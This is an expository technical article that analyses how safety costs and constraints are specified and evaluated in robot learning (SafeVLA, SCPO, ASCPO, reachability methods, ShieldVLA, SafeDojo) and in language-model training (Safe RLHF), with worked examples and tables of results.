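SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 to every violation. For a trajectory-level predicate, it assigns that cost to the last step of the violating segment, even if the mistake came earlier. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule to avoid the biases of a hand-designed signal, and they expect that better ways of identifying which steps caused a violation would let the policy learn from fewer runs.

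### From definitions to code

The code for blind spots uses the object the robot has just hit, the set of objects now in view, and a queue of objects it has seen before. It works like this:

1. Check whether the object is in view. If it is, the step is safe.
2. If it is out of view, check whether it is in the queue. If it is, the step is unsafe.
3. If it is neither in view nor in the queue, the step is safe.
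4. Update the queue.

A robot therefore incurs a cost for backing into a stool it passed a moment ago, but not for backing into one it never looked at. This makes sense as a test of memory, since a robot can't remember what it hasn't seen, but it is an odd measure of damage, because the collision does the same harm in both cases. A policy could in principle lower this cost by looking around less, although there is no evidence that the trained one does.

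Corners are places where the robot has little room to manoeuvre. In an example on Zhang and colleagues' project website, a robot searching for a rolling pin gets trapped in a narrow hallway, where a door frame creates a blind spot, and keeps hitting the furniture. If each collision adds 1 to the cost, a robot trapped for a hundred steps can accumulate a higher cost from one mistake than another robot does from many separate ones.

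The code for the other three predicates also departs from their names or definitions in places:

- **Fragile collection.** The code groups movable objects that stand close together. It reports a violation if the robot touches an object in a group and that object's status has changed. Nothing in it tests whether the objects are fragile, so a pile of cushions can count while a vase on its own may not. The definition is about damage to neighbouring objects, but the code has no exception for the object the robot was told to pick up. Unless another part of the program removes the target first, lifting it out of a group would itself be a violation.
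- **Critical point.** The simulator gives every object a small push in a random direction, for example 0.2 newtons, lets the physics run, and restores the scene. Objects that moved further than a threshold count as unstable. If one of them is also among the objects whose status has changed, the step is unsafe. This measures how easily an object moves, so a ball on the floor may pass as critical. A knife at the edge of a table may not, if the random push goes away from the edge.
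- **Dangerous equipment.** The code compares the objects whose status has changed with a list that includes gas, handsaws, grenades and arrows, and reports a violation if the robot is touching one of them. The definition forbids any interaction, including with an active stovetop. But a robot that rests its arm on a stove without changing anything about the stove would pass this test.

Zhang and colleagues need a simulator to compute the cost because the push test involves nudging every object and then putting the scene back exactly as it was, which nobody can do in a real kitchen. No one will compute these predicates in a real home, so the trained policy has to rely there on what it learned in simulation about how unstable objects look.

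### A bump into an armchair

Suppose the robot drives into a heavy armchair in the middle of a large room, with the chair in full view. By the descriptions above, this appears to violate none of the five predicates. The robot can see the chair and has space around it. The chair is not on the list of dangerous objects, is not part of a cluster of small things, and wouldn't move if pushed lightly. The corner predicate might apply if the robot became wedged against the chair.

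In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues define two indicator costs instead of five predicates. The robot cost is 1 at any step in which the robot collides with an object that could damage its hardware, presumably including an armchair. The object cost is 1 when an object shifts or turns by more than a threshold between consecutive steps.

Both versions report the same measurements. For Safety-ObjNav, the earlier one gives the safety-trained policy a robot cost of 1.698 and an object cost of 0.156, which add up to the later version's total of 1.854. The sums over all three tasks also match, so we can't tell from the totals whether a plain bump has a cost of 1 or 0. The difference could be large, since the robot cost makes up 92% of the safety-trained policy's Safety-ObjNav total and 97% of FLaRe's. If plain bumps have zero cost, the policy learns to protect the furniture only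 in the special situations that the predicates describe.

### Results by task

The table compares the safety-trained policy with FLaRe. Costs are averages per episode, and the budget is 20% of FLaRe's cost.

| Task | Success, FLaRe → SafeVLA | FLaRe cost | Budget | SafeVLA cost | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 82.2% → 86.5% | 12.356 | 2.471 | 1.854 | 85% |
| Safety-PickUp | 91.2% → 92.8% | 7.076 | 1.415 | 0.372 | 95% |
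| Safety-Fetch | 60.5% → 63.7% | 43.364 | 8.673 | 8.084 | 81% |
| Sum | | 62.796 | | 10.310 | 83.58% |

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is an 83.58% reduction in the cost of safety violations, summed across three tasks. Safety-Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines this figure. The improvement on Safety-Fetch alone would have reduced the total by 56%, and the improvements on the other two tasks alone would have reduced it by 27%. The plain average of the three tasks' reductions is 87%, so summing the costs did not exaggerate the improvement here.

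The size of the cut also depends closely on the budget chosen. A budget of 20% of FLaRe's cost requires a cut of at least 80%, and the policy's cut was slightly larger. In Safety-ObjNav, Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 10% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, and the policy's cost again ended up just below the limit each time, at 1.162 and 5.909. The success rates are more informative. Success was 82.2% with the tightest budget, the same as FLaRe's, and 86.5% and 86.8% with the looser ones. At least here, the robot could avoid most of these violations and still do its task, unlike many of the navigating robots in Safety Gym.

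The table's cost for Safety-Fetch is uncertain because SafeVLA reports it as 8.084 in the main comparison and as 8.984 in the baseline for changes in the scenery. With the higher value, the policy would be slightly over budget on that task, and the headline reduction would be about 82%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The penalty lowered the cost to 4.755 on Safety-ObjNav and 18.190 on Safety-Fetch, but success also fell, to 75% and 45%. On Safety-PickUp, the cost was 7.496, slightly higher than without the penalty. They tried only one weight, so a better one may exist, though Roy and colleagues' experiments with video game characters suggest that finding it might take a long search.

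The policy is also less dangerous when it fails. In the extreme failures that Zhang and colleagues single out on their website, its cost was 2.20 and FLaRe's was 71.68. Across the test episodes, FLaRe's high-cost runs tended to be its failed ones, whereas a statistical test found no such link for the safety-trained policy. That result fits the examples, though it doesn't prove that cost and success are independent. Stopping early may account for part of the difference, because the policy can end an episode at any time and a robot that stops after 50 steps has little time to accumulate cost. Measuring cost per step would help to distinguish careful movement from early stopping.

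Zhang and colleagues say the safety training eliminated episodes with a cost above 10. This is hard to reconcile with the mean cost of 8.1 or 9.0 on Safety-Fetch, so the claim probably describes the tasks with lower costs. The constraint limits only the average cost, and they suggest adding conditional value at risk as a measure in future work.

SafeVLA also tests the policy with unfamiliar lighting, colours and materials, and the website describes the impact as minimal. That is true of success, which fell by a few percentage points at most, but the cost changed more. With new colours for walls, floors and other surfaces, it rose from 1.854 to 3.095 on Safety-ObjNav and from 8.984 to 15.337 on Safety-Fetch. Both values are well below FLaRe's cost in familiar scenery, but they exceed the budget, which the policy had met in ordinary houses.

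### Frequent violations and serious ones

Each violation adds 1 to the episode cost, so the most common kinds of violation dominate the total. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by predicate, corners and blind spots make up about 94% of the base model's cost, while fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment together make up about 6%. A policy could therefore halve its cost by scraping fewer door frames while knocking over just as many glasses.

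The breakdown for dangerous equipment shows how little the total reveals about a rare hazard:

| Policy | Dangerous-equipment cost |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.218 |
| SafeVLA | 0.065 |
| FLaRe | 0.020 |

Safety training cut this cost by 70% from the base model, to 0.065, but FLaRe, which never trained on the cost, scored 0.020. The safety-trained policy therefore had more contact with grenades, handsaws and similar objects than FLaRe did, despite a far lower total cost. In a test set of 200 episodes, the gap would come to about nine steps, and a single bad episode could account for all of them. This is weak evidence that safety training makes the hazard worse, but better evidence that the total cost would hardly change if it did.

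For example, one hypothetical policy might scrape a corner three times per episode and never touch anything dangerous, while another scrapes a corner once per episode and knocks over a gas canister in every second episode. Their average costs are 3 and 1.5, so under the Safety-ObjNav budget of about 2.5, only the policy that knocks over gas canisters passes.

Zhang and colleagues justify binary costs by saying that severity often depends heavily on context. A knife on the floor matters more if there is a toddler in the house, and any table of weights would be wrong for some homes. But binary costs also amount to a table of weights, with every violation weighted equally. They treat a scraped door frame as being as bad as a toppled gas canister, which is wrong in nearly every home. Severity also varies within a predicate. The website labels contact with a cooler on the floor as a dangerous-equipment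 violation, just like contact with a harpoon.

Separate budgets would avoid part of the difficulty, because a designer could allow two corner scrapes per episode and almost no contact with dangerous equipment without deciding how many scrapes are as bad as touching a gas canister. Training would be harder, though, because rare events give the learner few violations to learn from. Zhang and colleagues plan to weight violations by severity and link constraints to the instruction. Currently, the same five rules apply to every task, and the code as written would assign a cost even when someone asks the robot to fetch the handsaw.

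### Training without the hazards

A predicate affects what the policy learns only if the situation it describes comes up in training. For example, a robot that never enters a narrow hallway during training incurs no cost for getting stuck in one. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose scenes that provoke violations. When they trained a policy without these hazardous scenes, its average cost was 5.01, compared with 1.854 for the full method.

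That is about twice the budget but still less than half of FLaRe's 12.356 on Safety-ObjNav, so a policy can learn a good deal about avoiding collisions from training in ordinary houses. The policy probably met its budget in the training houses and then encountered more hazards in the test, since the constraint covers only the average cost over the training scenes. If a designer writes a perfect predicate for gas canisters but trains the policy in houses without any, the policy will record no violations in training and will not learn to avoid canisters.

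### Asking GPT-4 for missing predicates

To check whether the five predicates were complete, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose safety predicates and measured how far the original five covered them. Coverage was between 95% and 100%.

Adding the proposed rules to Safety-CHORES would achieve very little, because nearly everything they flag already counts as a violation. This overlap also makes it less likely that the researchers overlooked an obvious kind of collision.

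The test can't show that the five predicates cover the harms of a real household, because both sets of rules have to run on the same simulator. The code reads positions, contacts, changes of status and which objects are in view. Suppose GPT-4 had proposed that the robot must not drip raw chicken juice on the salad. The simulation has no juice, so someone measuring coverage would have to leave the rule out of the percentage or translate it into something the program can compute, such as contact between two objects. The five predicates already include rules about contact, so the translated rule would count as covered. The comparison would give a high figure even if most household harms were missing from both sets.

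The percentage also has the same problem with frequency. If coverage counts violations, a rule about common collisions can bring it close to 100% even when a rare and serious event isn't covered. A more demanding test would start outside the simulator, for instance with a list of accidents that happen in homes, and count how many the program could detect at all. The list could include hot liquid, a frightened child and a robot parked in front of the only exit.

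### Tasks that succeed unsafely

On Zhang and colleagues' website, a baseline robot looking for a bowl pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly hits a drawer as it extends its arm. It then picks up the bowl, and the episode counts as a success.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how common such successes are in two widely used sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO for work at a table and RoboCasa-365 for work in a kitchen. Despite the name, the benchmark comes from a different group, and SafeVLA's policy is not among the 24 it covers. The researchers left the tasks and policies unchanged, recorded what happened during each episode, and checked the recordings afterwards against eight limits:

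| What the benchmark monitors | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Peak force across all recorded contacts | 200 newtons |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 millimetres |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15 degrees |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 centimetres |
| Torque in a joint | 87 newton-metres |
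| The arm touching itself | never |

They took the limits from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references so that the tested policies' behaviour wouldn't influence the limits. SafeVLA's budget, by contrast, depends entirely on how badly FLaRe behaved.

Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, and they broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of their episodes. In the kitchen tasks, policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful episodes. More capable policies weren't safer on these tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, 81.9%, but it stayed within every limit in only 50.1% of its episodes, which ranked sixth out of nine. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones contained a violation.

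Fan and colleagues also measure severity, which a binary cost cannot do. A contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons each break the limit of 200 once. For every violation they compute

depth = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit))

For contact force, the severe level is 400 newtons, so 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005 and 500 newtons has a depth of 1. An episode's score is the depth of its deepest violation, or zero if it has none, and a policy's score is the average over episodes. The two kinds of measurement can rank policies in opposite ways. Among the nine policies in the kitchen, π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, but the worst severity score, at 0.318, partly because it rarely succeeded at all and the severity score includes failures.

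The severity score also misses some differences. One hard blow counts as much as twenty, and every force of 400 newtons or more has the same depth. An arm that touches itself always has a depth of 1, however light the contact. Fan and colleagues set a severe level for each limit separately, so equal depth doesn't mean equal harm, as they acknowledge. A designer who cares about both repetition and force needs both numbers.

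The recordings show another problem with summing a cost over steps. On LIBERO, a typical violation of a force limit lasted one step, while a bystander object that the robot had pushed too far typically stayed out of place for more than 40. A cost of 1 for every step outside the limits would therefore add up to 1 for a hard blow and more than 40 for a displaced salt shaker. SafeVLA's earlier object cost partly avoids this because it depends on how much an object moves from one step to the next. But a robot that pushes slowly enough can move an object across the table without exceeding that cost's threshold.

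Some of the violations may come from the tasks themselves. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful episode. Perhaps no tested policy was careful enough, or perhaps the task can't be done without the contact that breaks the limit, in which case the limit is wrong for that task. Fan and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Unlike SafeVLA, they switch off limits that a task obviously requires the robot to break, so tilting a wine bottle is not a violation when the instruction is to put it in a rack.

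Binary labels can still improve a policy. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 episodes from π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, on one group of LIBERO tasks. From these they formed 607 pairs of successful episodes that started from the same position, with only one safe episode in each pair. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe episode. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This method needs no budget or multiplier, but the designer can't specify how many violations are acceptable.

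Fan and colleagues list harms that their benchmark doesn't cover, including heat damage, actual spills of liquid, and a robot coming too close to a person. The simulated rooms contain no people. The simulators also smooth out brief impacts, so the forces are only approximate. In a small trial with a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The researchers judged this by labelling videos and checking two of the eight kinds of limit.

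## Limiting the worst step instead of the total

A cost function for collisions assigns a cost when the collision happens, which is too late for the policy to prevent it. The decision that caused it may have come many steps earlier, in a state with zero cost. To keep the cost of every step under a limit, the policy therefore has to act differently well before any cost appears.

### Too close to stop

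Suppose the delivery robot drives straight down a narrow corridor towards a wall, and touching the wall has a cost of 1. The robot can brake at up to a = 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from a speed of v. At 2 metres per second, that is 2 metres. If the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall at this speed, its cost is still zero, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 metre per second.

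| Speed | Stopping distance, dry floor | Stopping distance, wet floor (half the braking) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 4 m |

The failure set contains the states that carry a cost, which here are those where the robot touches the wall. The feasible set contains the states from which the robot can still avoid every future violation, which here means its distance to the wall is at least v²/(2a). A sixth of all combinations of speeds up to 2 metres per second and distances up to 4 metres belong to neither set, because they have zero cost but make a collision unavoidable. On the wet floor the share is a third, although the cost function is the same.

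A fixed safety margin suits only one speed. On the dry floor, a half-metre margin is right at 1 metre per second, but too small for a faster robot and larger than a slower one needs.

The ordinary episode cost includes the later collision, so an agent can learn from enough crashes to brake earlier. But a positive budget still allows some crashes, and a sum over steps depends on how long each contact lasts. Two methods train on the worst step instead.

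### Charging only for a new maximum

The first method turns the maximum into a sum. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO), add the highest cost so far, M, to the state. At each step they charge only the amount by which the new cost c exceeds it:

Dₜ = max(cₜ − Mₜ, 0)

The first step counts in full. For five steps with invented costs, this gives:

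| Step | Cost c | Highest cost before, M | Charge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.4 | | 0.8 |

The charges add up to 0.8, the cost of the worst step. Existing methods for sums can therefore limit the maximum with a single constraint instead of one for every step.

SCPO requires this maximum, averaged over episodes, to stay within a limit w. With an indicator cost, it counts only the first violation in each episode, as the carpet automaton did, so w limits the probability that an episode contains a violation.

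The training method extends CPO, which makes small policy updates that should each respect the constraint. An SCPO update must satisfy

J_D + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) ε √(δ/2) ≤ w

J_D is the expected maximum under the current policy, and E[A_D] is the estimated change in it. The last term allows for error and grows with the number of steps H, the permitted change in the policy δ, and ε, the largest expected change at any one state. Zhao and colleagues prove that a policy that meets this condition keeps its expected maximum within w. In practice they estimate the terms from samples, and when no update meets the condition, they make one that only reduces cost.

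The charges are also harder to learn to predict than ordinary costs. Once the worst step of an episode has passed, every remaining charge is zero, so zeros dominate the training data. Zhao and colleagues discard zeros until the zero and nonzero examples are balanced. With a simulated drone, this raised the return and brought the cost close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in 2023 on an extended version of Safety Gym, with robots ranging from a moving point to a humanoid with 17 controls. The 14 test settings paired different robots with circular hazards, floating spherical hazards or pillars. They compared SCPO with eight other methods: an unconstrained learner, five methods that train under a constraint, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, and two that correct unsafe actions. Every method except the unconstrained learner had a cost limit of zero. They report that SCPO brought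 the episode cost close to zero in nearly all the tasks they discuss, and that the other methods with this limit did not. In one test with the point robot, SCPO's expected maximum cost was between 0.01 and 0.05 during training, which is small but above the limit.

"State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization" attributes SCPO's success to limiting the maximum cost of any step. But when costs are non-negative, a total budget of zero already requires every step to have zero cost, so at that limit the exact constraints of SCPO and CPO allow the same policies. SCPO's advantage must come from how it learns, perhaps because it doesn't discount costs. A comparison with a positive limit would reveal more about how the two specifications differ.

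The humanoid had the lowest cost per step with SCPO, but a higher episode cost than with several other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher episode cost to longer, more cautious routes around hazards. But a longer route outside the hazards would add steps without adding cost, so the humanoid must also have accumulated more cost from violations. SCPO permits this because, after a step with a cost of 0.8, the robot can repeat that violation for the rest of the episode without further penalty.

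### From an average to a probability

An acceptable average can hide a few episodes with a very bad worst step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), therefore limit the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance:

mean + k · variance ≤ w

They prove that an episode's worst step then stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. If the variance is always 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), a probability of 95% requires k ≈ 21.8, so the mean must be about 0.87 below the limit. The gap is wide because the result holds for any distribution. If the maxima followed a normal distribution, a gap of 0.33 would be enough.

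The designer must know ψ before choosing k. With k = 10, the formula guarantees 80% if ψ is 0.04 but only 50% if ψ is 0.01. With a limit of zero, the variance term does not change the exact constraint, because a non-negative cost with a mean of zero has zero variance.

Zhao and colleagues report that ASCPO reduced violations more than earlier methods did on simulated locomotion tasks while keeping rewards high. They describe it as the first policy-optimisation method to ensure a high probability of meeting per-step constraints without knowing the robot's dynamics. The earlier SCPO paper acknowledges that nobody can guarantee zero violations during training without that knowledge.

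### Learning the worst violation ahead

Control engineers have long computed feasible sets directly, with a technique called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that learn the same quantity from experience. For an environment without randomness, it satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) }

where h(s) ≥ 0 is the cost in the current state and s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is therefore the worst violation still to come if the robot does its best to avoid it. In the corridor, let h be the speed of impact. For a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, V is 0 at a distance of 2 metres or more, 1 at 1.5 metres and about 1.4 at 1 metre. The cost is zero at all these distances, but V distinguishes the feasible states from the others.

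The classical approach divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the failure set. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and engineers have used this approach with at most six variables. The survey lists learned versions with up to 112 variables, most of them lidar readings.

Many of these methods optimize reward only in states where V indicates that the robot can stay safe. Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (Yu et al., 2022) does this with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. In infeasible states the multiplier grows without limit, so the reward there stops mattering. Ganai and colleagues report that this method solved Safety Gym tasks with fixed hazards and obstacles, whereas the feasibility gating that Tetteh and Fleming tried on PointGoal1 failed.

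Once the robot is outside the feasible set, V does not penalise violations smaller than the worst one. If a violation of 0.8 is already unavoidable, the robot can continue with violations of 0.5 forever without making its worst step any worse. Ganai addressed this in 2023 with RESPO, a method that minimises total cost in infeasible states. Without a discount, the total stays finite only if the robot eventually gets out of danger. The total is therefore a better guide outside the feasible set, even if the maximum is better while the robot is still inside it.

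RESPO also handles randomness, for which the definition of V above isn't suitable. It estimates the probability φ that the robot will ever commit a violation, then weights the reward by 1 − φ and the total cost by φ. The method requires an indicator cost, so it doesn't measure how severe the worst violation would be.

### ShieldVLA's feasibility gate

*ShieldVLA*, published in September 2026, applies reachability to robots that act on images and instructions. It uses a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. A network Q estimates the lowest margin that will follow an action. Training then works like this:

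1. Estimate Q for the action the policy prefers in the current state.
2. If Q is above a threshold δ, update the policy on task reward alone.
3. Otherwise, ignore the reward and move the policy towards actions with a higher Q.

Training adjusts the third step's weight like a Lagrange multiplier, so a budget still has an influence, but only through states that Q marks as unsafe. The finished policy runs without the gate.

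SafeVLA took its costs from the simulator, whereas ShieldVLA gets its margins from Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. For a wheeled robot, the model scores each camera image on five questions:

| Question about the image | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| Is it heading towards one? | 4 |
| How much room does it have to manoeuvre? | 3 |
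| How hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |

A simple statistical model converts the weighted sum into a margin. It is trained only on whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, so every image in an unsafe episode is labeled unsafe, including harmless ones from the beginning.

None of the questions is about speed, so an image of the corridor wall gets the same margin whether the agent is moving at 1 or 2 metres per second. The network Q can compensate by learning what tends to happen next, but only if the speed can be inferred from its input.

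The researchers tested ShieldVLA on five simulated benchmarks. Success requires reaching the goal without any violation.

| Benchmark | Success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Episode cost | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (a car seen from above) | 22% → 32% | 2.66 → 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav (a wheeled robot) | 34% → 54% | 14.6 → 6.9 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 59% → 68% | 1.82 → 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 34% → 49% | 8.98 → 5.50 | 39% |
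| Franka-Reach (an arm and one obstacle) | 34% → 45% | 13.4 → 3.5 | 74% |

The headline claims are an average cost reduction of 57% and a rise in success of 13 percentage points. The success figure matches the table, but the five cost reductions average 47%, and comparing total costs gives a reduction of 55%. The improvement is substantial either way, though between 32% and 68% of episodes still ended in failure or contained a violation.

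A further test on TurtleBot-Nav helps to locate the source of the improvement. The researchers kept the same Q but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state:

| Method | Success | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Q as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| Q as a gate | 54% | 6.9 |

Most of the cost reduction already appeared with the penalty, so it probably came from the learned safety value and the image scores. The gate mainly raised success, which fits its design because the gate leaves the reward unchanged wherever the robot seems safe.

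### What a learned safety value guarantees

If V were exact, a robot that stayed in the feasible set would never commit a violation. But *ShieldVLA* calls its safety claims empirical, because its convergence proof doesn't carry over to a neural network trained on limited data.

Even a perfectly trained network would have a problem with the formula it learns from:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), best Q in the next state }

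The first term makes learning converge, but Ganai and colleagues point out that the solution only approximates the true reachability value. Suppose the current margin is 1, every action leads to a lasting violation with a margin of −0.04, and γ is 0.95. Then Q is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−0.04) = 0.012, which is positive even though the violation is certain.

As printed, the training formula also multiplies the margin of an episode's last step by 1 − γ, though the accompanying text says the step keeps its full margin. If the program follows the formula, a crash that ends an episode counts for only 1% of its depth at γ = 0.99. The formula may just be a misprint.

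A threshold above zero gives some protection against such errors. On Dubins-VL, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 with the same trained Q cut the episode cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised success from 42% to 46%. Zero would have been the right threshold if Q had been exact, so the large drop in cost suggests that the learned boundary was slightly wrong in places the robot often visited. The researchers acknowledge that δ must be tuned by hand where unsafe events are very rare, since Q can learn the boundary only from states that the robot reaches.

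The image scores are another source of error. On a set of difficult TurtleBot images taken before contact, the scorer's AUC was 0.61 with two extra questions and 0.51 without them, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUC on Safety-CHORES Nav was 0.55. A smaller scorer did no better than chance on the TurtleBot images with the original questions, yet the policy trained with it succeeded in 56% of episodes at a cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the policy trained with the larger scorer. This makes it doubtful that accurate scoring explains most of the improvement, although the scores may be more accurate on easier images.

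Replacing the scores with a binary collision signal reduced the cost on two of four benchmarks. On TurtleBot-Nav, the cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but success also fell, from 54% to 31%. On Safety-CHORES Fetch, success rose from 49% to 60% with the binary signal, but the cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14. The richer scores therefore changed the balance between safety and success but did not consistently make the robot safer.

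ShieldVLA handled unfamiliar colours and lighting better than SafeVLA. On TurtleBot-Nav, ShieldVLA's cost rose to 10.7 and SafeVLA's to 22.7. On Safety-CHORES Nav, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77. The gate operates only during training, which rules out the researchers' suggested explanation that Q becomes more cautious under visual uncertainty and triggers the gate earlier.

SCPO and ASCPO have a theory that relates estimates to the limit, because errors are easier to bound in a sum than in a maximum. In the ASCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues say they know of no such bounds for learned reachability methods. But their own practical algorithms also rely on sampled estimates, so this advantage is partly theoretical.

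### Predicted contacts and run-time filters

Another option is to predict a plan's costs before the robot carries it out. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) trains a robot arm inside a model that generates video of what would happen after each action. A small network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest predicted probabilities, and Lagrangian training keeps the mean of this cost at or below 0.2.

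This is a compromise between the worst step and the total. A run with three certain contacts and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, so it passes. A fourth contact raises the cost to 0.25. A single brief collision would be well within the limit, however violent, because the cost doesn't measure force.

The test used SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of completed tasks that involved a collision. WMPO also trains in a video model, but without a safety constraint. AEGIS is a run-time filter that Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *VLSA* in December 2025.

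| Method | Completed | Completed without collision | Collisions among completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |

SafeDojo leads SafeVLA because it completes more tasks; the share of attempts with collisions is about the same for both. With the obstacles moved into the arm's path and no retraining, its lead in collision-free success almost disappeared, at 49.6% compared with 49.5%. On a real arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of its attempts without collision across five tasks, but there were few trials.

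The contact predictor was much more accurate than ShieldVLA's scorer, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.97, though on a different test. It learned from 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without for each group of tasks. The trained policy had a mean predicted cost of 0.10, half the budget, but *SafeDojo* warns that this doesn't show that the deployed robot satisfies the original constraint.

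AEGIS leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its actions as the robot moves. It uses a control barrier function, a safety margin that may shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. In the corridor, this margin could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, so AEGIS would start braking before the robot left the feasible set. This can give a mathematical guarantee, but only if the geometry is accurate and the camera is well calibrated.

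In these tests, the filter halved the share of completed tasks with collisions but reduced completion from 52.1% to 32.4%. The comparison comes from SafeDojo, and AEGIS's developers might have tuned the filter better. ShieldVLA reports a similar trade-off for VisionCBF, another barrier method. On Safety-CHORES Nav, VisionCBF had a lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 compared with 1.44) but succeeded in only 24% of episodes, compared with 45% for the unprotected policy.

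## A safety cost learned from human labels: Safe RLHF

A robot's cost can start from distances, contacts and speeds, but no measurement of a chatbot's text alone separates harmful answers from harmless ones. For example, "The side door stays unlocked until nine" is a useful reply to a courier and a dangerous one to a burglar. A predicate that searches for the word "unlocked" would match in both cases, and would miss a harmful reply that used other words.

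*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns the cost from people's judgments. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on that network's scores. Safe RLHF trains two scoring networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

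### Learning the cost from comparisons and labels

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. The trajectory is the whole answer. The cost model scores only complete answers.

Annotators first mark each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, which include hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. Dai and colleagues took this scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of such labels. The annotators then compare answers to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 66.5% for safety and 69% for helpfulness,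 compared with 61.7% when a single ranking covered both.

Let y₁ be the more harmful of two answers and y₂ the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

where C is the learned cost (which also depends on the prompt) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two fall when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

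If y₁ is unsafe and y₂ is safe, a cost of 2 for y₁ and −1 for y₂ gives a loss of about 0.49. Swapping the costs raises the loss to about 6.49.

The comparison alone could not set a limit, because adding 100 to both costs leaves their difference unchanged. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. As a rough guide, σ(C) is the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe, so a cost of −1 corresponds to 27%, 0 to 50% and 8 to 99.97%.

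### The constraint and the 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues first write down the strict requirement that every possible answer have a cost of at most zero. They say this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they relax it to an expected-cost constraint:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

R is the learned reward, and the average runs over prompts x and the model's answers y. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

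The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In each round, researchers collected fresh answers and labels, retrained both scoring networks, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. According to the annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

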